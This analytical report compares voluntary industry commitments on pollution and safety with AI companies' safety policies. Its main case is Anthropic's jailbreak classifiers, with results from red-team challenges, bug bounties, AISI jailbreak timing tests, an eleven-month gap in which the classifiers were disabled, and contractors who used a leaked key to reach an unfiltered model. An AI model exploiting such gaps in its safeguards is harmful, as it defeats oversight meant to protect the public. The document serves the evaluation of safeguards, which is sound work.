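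Competition should therefore make a promise to pause much harder to keep than a promise to build a safeguard. Engineers can develop a classifier guard while the model is in training, and if the guard is ready by release, the company loses no time to its rivals.

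## Studies of voluntary commitments in other industries

Researchers can more easily test whether promises change behaviour in industries where many firms made one, many others didn't, and somebody measured the results. Pollution is the best-documented case, but even the closest equivalents to an AI company's safety policy differ from it in important ways. Responsible Care, in the US chemical industry, is a joint scheme run by a trade association. A government regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran the 33/50 programme. Corporate greenhouse gas targets are the closest to unilateral commitments, because each company sets its own.

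### Selection bias

Comparing firms that joined a voluntary scheme with firms that didn't is open to selection bias, as is comparing AI companies, because the firms that joined might have behaved differently even without the scheme.

Comparing a scheme's members with outsiders can overstate or understate its effect, depending on which firms join. Suppose a scheme makes each member cut its pollution by one extra percentage point a year. If it attracts conscientious firms that would have cut pollution by 5% a year anyway, while outsiders cut theirs by 2%, members cut 6% and the scheme appears to add four points instead of one. If it attracts struggling firms that want advice or protection from criticism, they might have cut only 1% without it, while outsiders cut 4%. Members then cut 2%, and the scheme appears to have done harm even though it helped.

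### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and made adopting them a condition of membership. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress.

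In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from plants above a certain size, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

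Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. But King and Lenox also found that firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join, so this simple comparison may have made the scheme look worse than it was. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, which in effect compares a firm with itself before and after it joins. That method accounts better for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, but it relies only on firms that joined or left during the study. There were few of these, as membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

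Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the scheme's effect, because non-members improved partly as a result of it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influence a firm's decision to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less, and its Louisiana plant may enter the scheme for reasons unrelated to local conditions. With this correction, members' plants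 polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside the scheme, while the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in members' pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7–9% in only some of their calculations. So there is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce members' pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

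The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but they differ by more than a factor of four, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

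A plausible reason the same scheme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may not notice. Shared advice about plant safety would then have helped firms do something they already wanted to do. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident also hurt other firms, and that this damage grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The industry therefore had a collective reason to care about accidents, and its reputation could recover even if its members' pollution didn't improve.

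In 2002 an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that critics were studying an old version of the scheme and that a modernised management system had replaced the codes. From 2005 members also had to be certified by an independent third party, a reform that the early results seemed to call for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Both studies might have missed a small benefit, but certification clearly didn't fix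 the scheme's problems.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, this programme had numerical goals, and outsiders could follow progress in the public emissions data. The EPA relied on encouragement, giving participants the positive feedback and awards described in Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

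Releases of the chemicals fell, but researchers disagree about whether the programme was responsible. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating chemical companies cut their releases by more than non-participants, but not by enough to meet the programme's goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied individual plants whose parent companies had all signed up, and found that a plant's participation did not cause the fall in its releases between 1991 and 1995. However, another plant-level analysis, covering 1988 to 1995, found that participants' releases fell significantly faster than non-participants', and that using company-level records of participation understated the effect.

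The choice of comparison probably explains some of this disagreement. If joining led a company to improve all of its plants, comparing plants inside participating companies would miss the improvement. Companies could also count cuts they had already made, because the baseline year was three years before the programme began. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and separate rules required companies to phase them out whether or not they joined.

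The programme may not have been purely voluntary in practice, either. Innes and Sam (2008) investigated whether firms joined because they expected gentler enforcement of other pollution rules. To the extent that they did, any success was partly due to the regulator's existing powers, and a company acting entirely on its own initiative couldn't expect the same result.

### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

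*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened when 1,041 firms' emissions targets came due in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys.

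They found that 633 firms (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome. One example is Finnair, Finland's national airline. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's 2020 target had disappeared from its financial statements by the time it was due, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. Counting only the firms that reported an outcome would raise the success rate from 61% to 88%.

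Some of these firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But of the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from published emissions, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic doesn't explain the pattern, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Compared with firms that met their targets, those that failed saw no significant drop in share price, environmental ratings or media sentiment, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet firms' ratings and coverage had improved when they first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from a promise it didn't keep. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of these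 targets are at risk.

The three failures that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. In the days around the news, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse, though two share prices are weak evidence. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, which seems to be how journalists found out, so bad publicity may have hurt only the companies that disclosed their failures.

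The study didn't compare firms with targets to firms without them, so it can't show whether setting a target led any firm to cut emissions. Many of the 633 firms that met their targets might have made the same cuts anyway. Firms with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. They also reported their own progress. The findings about accountability are stronger because Jiang and colleagues compared firms that missed or dropped a target with firms that met one.

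### When promises changed behaviour

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The Institute twice gave the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

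| Scheme | Outside check | Consequence of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None required at first; certification from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | No reduction in members' pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| 33/50 programme | Public emissions data | No direct penalty | Disputed |
| 2020 emissions targets | Little, as most press coverage followed companies' own disclosures | Almost none | 61% met; effect on emissions unknown |
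| Nuclear safety institute | Government regulator | Possible shutdown | Fewer accident risks, according to Rees |

The table is consistent with the view that promises need penalties, but four schemes can't establish it. Nuclear power companies also had their own strong reasons to avoid a meltdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's article for Tuck School of Business, lists impartial evaluation and a threat from regulators or campaigners among the features of effective programmes. King has a stake in impartial evaluation, since he credits his research with helping to reform Responsible Care. However, the certification studies found no benefit from outside checks in that programme. Perhaps the certifiers mostly examined whether a company had the right management system, which is a poor guide to its emissions.

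A clear measure of success doesn't seem to be enough unless somebody looks at it and cares about the result. Chemical companies' toxic releases were public throughout, and climate targets specify a number and a date. Jiang and colleagues found that firms whose emissions got more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

Outside pressure can also backfire. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon, firms met fewer of their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer to abandon a target quietly where failure would have worse consequences. Similarly, the company in the worked example escapes a heavy penalty by deciding its model hasn't reached the threshold. The finding is only a correlation across countries, however, and firms in other countries may have reported their successes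 less accurately.

### What carries over to AI developers

The most useful lesson for AI is to track each promise until its due date, even if later versions of the policy drop it. A list of the commitments a company says it is currently meeting would omit any that had disappeared, as the 320 targets did. The Responsible Care codes also show how promises to follow a process can fall short. A company can provide the layers of defence and the monitoring that ASL-3 required without stopping many attackers, and ASL-3 set no minimum standard for how well those measures had to work.

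In some respects, AI companies should find it harder to hide poor safety practices. Only a handful are at the frontier, journalists and researchers follow them closely, and several organisations now score them on safety. A company with its own policy can't use an industry label to hide a poor record, as a heavily polluting chemical firm could. Because there are so few of them, AI companies may also find it easier to monitor one another, as nuclear companies did. But nuclear companies had little competitive pressure to neglect safety, and their regulator could close a reactor. Until recently AI developers had no comparable regulator, although laws such as California's SB 53 now impose some duties.

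The small number of companies makes the effect of their promises much harder to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a self-regulatory scheme at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group. Selection bias could also make strong promises look less effective than they are, because the developers that make them may have the most capable models and so the most to guard against. A company with weaker models could have fewer dangerous incidents without making any promise.

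Chemical accidents were common enough for researchers to count. The catastrophes that AI policies are meant to prevent haven't happened, and a year without one could mean that the safeguards worked or that the danger was small. AI safety also has no fixed unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A pound of arsenic released in 1996 is as toxic as a pound released in 1987, so King and Lenox could compare the two years directly. But AI models' abilities change every few months, attackers' methods improve, and Anthropic has repeatedly revised the thresholds that trigger its safeguards. A safeguard that blocks the same share of attacks as last year's may be much better or slightly worse, depending on how much harder attacks have become to block and how much more damage a successful one could do.

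## Jailbreak resistance at Anthropic: the main success claimed

Karnofsky's main example of a commitment changing Anthropic's behaviour is the company's work to make its models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. This is a better test case than most safety work because testers can roughly measure how hard a safeguard is to break, and Anthropic has published many of the results. But Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it, built the safeguards, organised most of the tests and decided that it had passed.

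### What the standard demanded

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard is the misuse half of Anthropic's ASL-3. It required the company to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities and to satisfy seven criteria. In its redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that it had met the criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered in May 2025 |
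|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | A public summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | Later layers of protection catch what earlier layers miss | Trained refusals, guards on inputs and outputs, and several ways to notice a jailbreak that beats both |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help | A public challenge, a bug bounty and pre-release tests |
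| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix breaches before they added much to the danger | Experiments in quickly retraining the guards |
| Monitoring | It had decided in advance what evidence would show the risk was acceptable, and how to review it | A list of warning signs and a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Customers with reduced safeguards face other controls that are just as good | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
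| Third-party environments | Models on partners' platforms meet the same criteria | Internal documents only |

The criteria don't include a pass mark, so Anthropic had to decide what "robust" meant. It argued that it couldn't set a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. Its qualitative test was to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might expect it to guard against unlikely routes too, or to stop every attack. It rejected those readings partly because they would be too burdensome for the benefit.

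This interpretation depends on Anthropic's assumption, made after consulting outside specialists, that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. When it first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use universal jailbreaks for AI models, and it saw its task as changing that.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would still be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At that rate, someone working on a weapon for 60 days could get help on at most 6 to 12 of those days. That limit would be a serious handicap if new questions kept coming up during the work, but much less of one if the attacker could save them up and ask them all in an afternoon. Anthropic admitted that it had no confident view on how much a short consultation could help,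 and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Making jailbreaks rare is a sensible engineering goal, but someone who had read only the policy, with its phrase "highly unlikely", could reasonably have expected stronger protection.

### What Anthropic built

The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. It might forbid help with making a chemical weapon but allow questions about household chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate some of these, rework others to resemble known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers to tell forbidden examples from allowed ones. One classifier checks what the user writes, and the other scores the answer as the model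 produces it and can cut it off partway through.

This method makes the guards fairly easy to update. If researchers discover a new danger or style of attack, they can revise the rules, generate more examples and retrain the guards.

Anthropic added five other safeguards, mostly to deal with people who get past the guards or have permission to avoid them:

- Offline detection. Stronger classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when they don't have to keep a user waiting.
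- Vetted exemptions. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can apply to use a model without the blocking. Staff check whether the organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's rules and has good security.
- A bug bounty. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with more for those that work on more questions and give better answers.
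- Threat intelligence. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and for stolen access keys belonging to exempt customers.
- Rapid response. Staff can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. A more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

The bounty is meant to pay more for jailbreaks than criminals would. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, the top payment works out at $520 an hour. Anthropic recognised that the bounty would stop working if jailbreaks became worth more on the black market, and promised to watch for that.

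### Anthropic's own tests

Sharma and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *Constitutional Classifiers* that January. Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack an early version, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the target questions in roughly as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, that version refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive to be practical.

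The researchers then built a version that needed less computing power and ran an automated test of it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary user traffic that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points with the classifiers, and computing use rose by 23.7%. The drop in successful attacks is large, but the test used a fixed set of attacks and didn't measure how the classifiers would do against a person who keeps adapting.

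A public challenge in February 2025 tested this more directly. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 of them got past the safeguards, but only four got answers to all eight. The fastest of the four needed an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even participants who had got answers to seven questions needed at least three hours of active effort for the last one.

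The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded, so it probably understates how long a typical participant would need. The participants also had an advantage over a real attacker, because an automated grader told them how close each answer was to passing. On the other hand, real attackers could share a working method with people who have no skill, so even four successes would be too many if one of those people posted the method online and Anthropic took a month to notice.

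Anthropic also compared the quality of the answers. For each of the eight questions, it listed specific details that an unguarded model often gave and counted how many appeared in the jailbroken answers. Overall, the jailbroken answers contained about 69% as many details as the unguarded ones. Anthropic concluded that jailbreaks often make a model less useful, but acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they passed and so had little reason to do better. The jailbroken answers also scored higher on one question, so the quality gap is weaker evidence than the hours participants spent trying to jailbreak the model.

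Neither study tested the guards that Anthropic went on to use. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers were smaller and that it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. It tried to fill this gap with automated tests before release:

- On a collection of successful attacks from the earlier bounty, the early version that had survived thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1%. The new version blocked 98.3%. The share that got through therefore fell from 6.9% to 1.7%.
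- On 10,000 variations of harmful biology questions, made with known jailbreak techniques, the new version blocked 99.7%.
- On two public sets of biology questions it blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic hadn't aimed for 100%, because the authors of those sets had left out the most dangerous material. The guards blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack.

All of these used questions or attacks that Anthropic already had. Testers in the bounty and other red-teaming also found several new methods for extracting dangerous information from the guarded system. Most of what they extracted was of poor quality, though Anthropic said the quality "has varied". It also said it had effective fixes for all of the methods.

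To test how well such fixes work, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks and tested it on the newer ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying the new classifier could take days. However, on a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more harmless training examples would help, but the classifier could still be a nuisance for biologists.

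Later versions have reduced this drawback. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a newer system wrongly refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. The system saves computing power by running a light check on every exchange and a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%.

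Several kinds of test, including one open to the public, suggest that beating the guards takes much more skill and time than beating trained refusals. This overall pattern is believable, but the exact level of protection is less certain. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK government's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing arrangements. If so, a good result from Anthropic's own testers may partly reflect their limited ability to find jailbreaks.

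### A precaution that took effect without proof

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't concluded that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it couldn't rule this out.

The policy required Anthropic to run the classifiers on a commercial product, and bear the costs, because danger was possible. If the policy had required compelling evidence of danger first, which Anthropic still lacked more than nine months later, the company could have kept the classifiers as a research project throughout that time.

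The activation also shows that Anthropic had the safeguards ready when its policy required them. It published the research in January, held the public challenge in February, and released the model in May. But the timing alone can't show that the policy was responsible, since a company that wanted the safeguards for other reasons might have followed the same schedule.

### Did the policy cause it?

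Karnofsky makes two causal claims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One is about research: he writes that Anthropic's researchers made Constitutional Classifiers a priority largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The other is about coordination, which he considers a large part of the story. He lists six kinds of work that even moderate resistance requires:

1. Building the guards into the systems that serve customers.
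2. Keeping those systems fast and cheap while the guards remain strong enough.
3. Changing the systems again whenever the guards change.
4. Handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests the guards block.
5. Deciding which customers deserve an exemption.
6. Making sure that partners who host the models run the same guards under the same rules.

The RSP declared a common goal and put one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of pursuing it. The officer took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the safeguards, and met regularly with staff from many departments. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what ASL-3 required of them.

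Karnofsky also credits the policy with protecting the safeguards once they were running, because staff would have to explain any change in the next public report. However, The Next Web's news article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions that the company has loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year. Loosening can be the right decision when a safeguard blocks too much legitimate science, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that having to explain a change doesn't always prevent it.

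Karnofsky's claim about research is the easier of the two to doubt. Jailbreaks are an interesting technical problem, and Anthropic's researchers had published work on them before Constitutional Classifiers, so some of them would probably have worked on defences anyway. Karnofsky also wasn't in the best position to see how Anthropic came to choose this research. By his account, he began advising on the RSP about a year after its adoption, which would be around the autumn of 2024, only a few months before the paper appeared. He saw the later rollout much more closely.

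Research interest doesn't explain the rollout well. A researcher can publish a paper on a new guard without persuading a product team to accept slower responses, or a sales team to accept that some biologists will be annoyed. None of the six kinds of work would make much of a publication, and several create problems for the people who have to do them. A company-wide commitment seems most likely to have mattered in the rollout.

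Customer demand is another possible explanation. It might explain a modest filter, or one that customers could switch off, but it doesn't readily explain a strict filter that customers must apply to be exempted from. Some businesses may prefer a supplier with a reputation for safety, but a biology company gains nothing from having its own harmless questions blocked, and the classifiers add to the cost of every conversation they check.

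Anthropic might also have introduced the guards because it expected regulation. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, four months after the activation, so the company wasn't complying with that law at the time. But it could have wanted to prepare for future laws or show lawmakers that strong safeguards were practical. Influencing regulation was one of the RSP's original aims, however, so this motive isn't fully separate from the policy.

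The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic's leaders worried about biological weapons and would have insisted on strong safeguards even without a formal policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, paraphrases an exchange with a critic in which Amodei, the chief executive, listed "crazy aggressive bio filtering" among the company's costly safety decisions. He was defending Anthropic's record, and he conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. But if the filters were as costly as he implied, his support must have helped keep them in place. The same leaders adopted the RSP, so it is very difficult to separate the policy's effect from that of their convictions.

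Even so, a chief executive can care about bioweapons without telling engineers that a partner's platform must run the same classifier, or who settles disputes about exemptions. The RSP defined success and put someone in charge. Anthropic might have done both in some other way, which Karnofsky's claim allows for.

He helped carry out ASL-3, so he is partly assessing his own work, and he still works at the company that benefits from the story. But he wrote his post to defend a rewrite that dropped hard commitments. A success under the old policy slightly complicates that defense, which makes his praise for it more credible than ordinary promotion.

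His doubt about whether the result was worth the effort also makes him more credible. He doesn't consider novices with chemical or biological weapons one of the very worst risks from AI, though he hopes some of the skills Anthropic built will help against greater dangers.

The coordination claim is plausible, and the research claim is somewhat less so. Neither has much support from anyone outside the company. Internal records from 2024 showing that teams declined to help until someone cited the policy would be good additional evidence, as would accounts from engineers who disagreed with the goal but did the work anyway.

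### Eleven months without the filters

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a serious failure. From May 2025, when the company first released models with the new guards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. On such platforms, people talk to a model and rate its answers, and companies use the ratings to improve the model.

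According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Clubic's French news article *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same totals. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had recruited and vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors couldn't have screened out even a CB-1 threat actor, someone who wants help with a known chemical or biological weapon.

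The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from logging what they detected, so no alerts reached the staff who were supposed to review them. The raw transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to go back through them to discover a problem.

This was a failure of defence in depth. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier guards miss 5% of attacks and later monitoring misses 20%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attacks escape both. But if one setting disables them together, every attack escapes both. The models' trained refusals remained, but Anthropic had introduced the classifiers because people could easily get around refusals.

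The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise under ASL-3 that trusted users with reduced safeguards would face alternative controls giving equivalent assurance. Anthropic manually vetted customers who applied for exemptions. The contractors were also exempt from blocking but did not go through that vetting, because nobody at the company seems to have realised they were exempt.

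Anthropic had anticipated a problem of this type in May 2025. In its safeguards report, it treated periods when the output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through as worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available, and it expected such failures to be rare. It also promised to keep an inventory of its models across products and to test whether the safeguards worked consistently in each. The gap opened that same month and lasted eleven months. The company's first Risk Report, in February 2026, also missed it. Anthropic has since explained that the people who wrote the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

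### What the review could and couldn't find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, which The Next Web breaks down as follows:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
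| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful had potential uses for both good and harm. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

That conclusion is probably right, because very few people want to build a biological weapon, and a would-be attacker would have needed to know that this route existed. But the review could have missed an attacker who worked as a red-teamer. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work and ended up among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 8%. If ten of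 the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short, since it believes an attacker needs sustained help. But a determined contractor could have held many short conversations. In his commentary on the report, thezvi questions Anthropic's assumption because he thinks an attacker might be stuck on one or two particular problems, in which case a single good answer could matter a great deal.

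Anthropic was more worried about what else it might have missed, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It therefore corrected its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. In the August report, it also raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, a better-publicised change made for different reasons.

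A second incident on the same platforms supports its caution. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. thezvi notes that the company also reviewed the logs, and he agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for weapons. Still, a year earlier Anthropic had considered a similar route unlikely, in which someone steals the key of a user exempt from the safeguards.

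These failures don't contradict the results of the jailbreak tests, since nobody had to defeat the classifiers. But hundreds of hours of red-teaming can only show how strong a safeguard is where it runs. The failures also complicate Karnofsky's account of coordination. The RSP seems to have brought together the teams that served customers and partners, whose work the policy clearly covered, but it didn't prompt anyone to ask whether the safeguards covered the company's own contractors.

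The later version of the policy deserves some credit for making this public. It requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, and Anthropic used this one to correct its earlier rating. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a rival about its own safeguards. It isn't clear whether Anthropic found the gap while preparing the reports or found it by other means and then used the report to announce it. Anthropic has since warned investors, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that its protections against weapons misuse could "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

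## Outside tests of jailbreak resistance across companies

Anthropic organised most of the tests of its own safeguards, so results from outsiders are a useful check. They also make it possible to compare companies, and to compare dangers that a company's thresholds cover with dangers they don't. Outside testers have found that some models resist jailbreaks far better than others, and that a model can be much harder to jailbreak on biological weapons than on other subjects. Advocates of thresholds would predict roughly this pattern. But testers often withhold the models' names, so it is hard to match a result to a particular commitment.

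### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Its red-teamers measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers to forbidden questions that are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. They had found one for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

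| What AISI compared | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The UK government described the first of these results as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The figure compares only two models, and AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both. AISI broke the older model with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the newer model, so blocking known attacks may account for much of the difference. Davies also calls expert time "a pretty rough metric".

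Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so jailbreak times from different years aren't directly comparable. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours a human expert needs will be a worse measure of how much effort an attack takes.

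The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that a model's resistance to attack depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Newer models are both more capable and better guarded, but AISI found little sign that they resist attacks better simply because they understand better when to refuse. A company may put more effort into its defences because of a threshold, but it could also have other reasons.

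### Biology compared with other subjects

AISI's comparison within one model is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. The company, its budget and the model were the same, but testers took about 30 times as long to get past the safeguards against biological misuse as those against other harms. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests. The first promises that Anthropic and OpenAI had to act on, in May and July 2025 respectively, also concerned biological weapons.

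A better test would measure jailbreak times for biology and the other subjects before and after the company made its promise, but Davies gave no earlier times for that company. Jailbreaks in the other subjects still took only about 10 minutes, so the safeguards there can't have gained more than that. If the company's biology safeguards were originally as weak as those of the older model in AISI's first comparison, they gained almost five hours.

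This is evidence against explanations such as a generally cautious company or general progress in training models to refuse, since either should have improved safeguards in both subjects. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the fear of biological weapons that led to it. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering customers. Because Davies named neither the model nor the other subjects, outsiders can't check which subjects the company's policy covered.

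The protection can be patchy even within biology. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, with no jailbreak at all.

### Which companies do better?

Publishing a safety framework doesn't seem to be enough to make a company's models resist jailbreaks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Yet AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent models. AISI didn't name the models, so its figures don't show how well models from Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta resist jailbreaks, or whether the companies with the firmest thresholds made the most resistant models.

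Some weaker evidence suggests a link. AISI cites work by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the added layers of protection that preceded the progress in biology. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This broadly matches how an if-then commitment should work.

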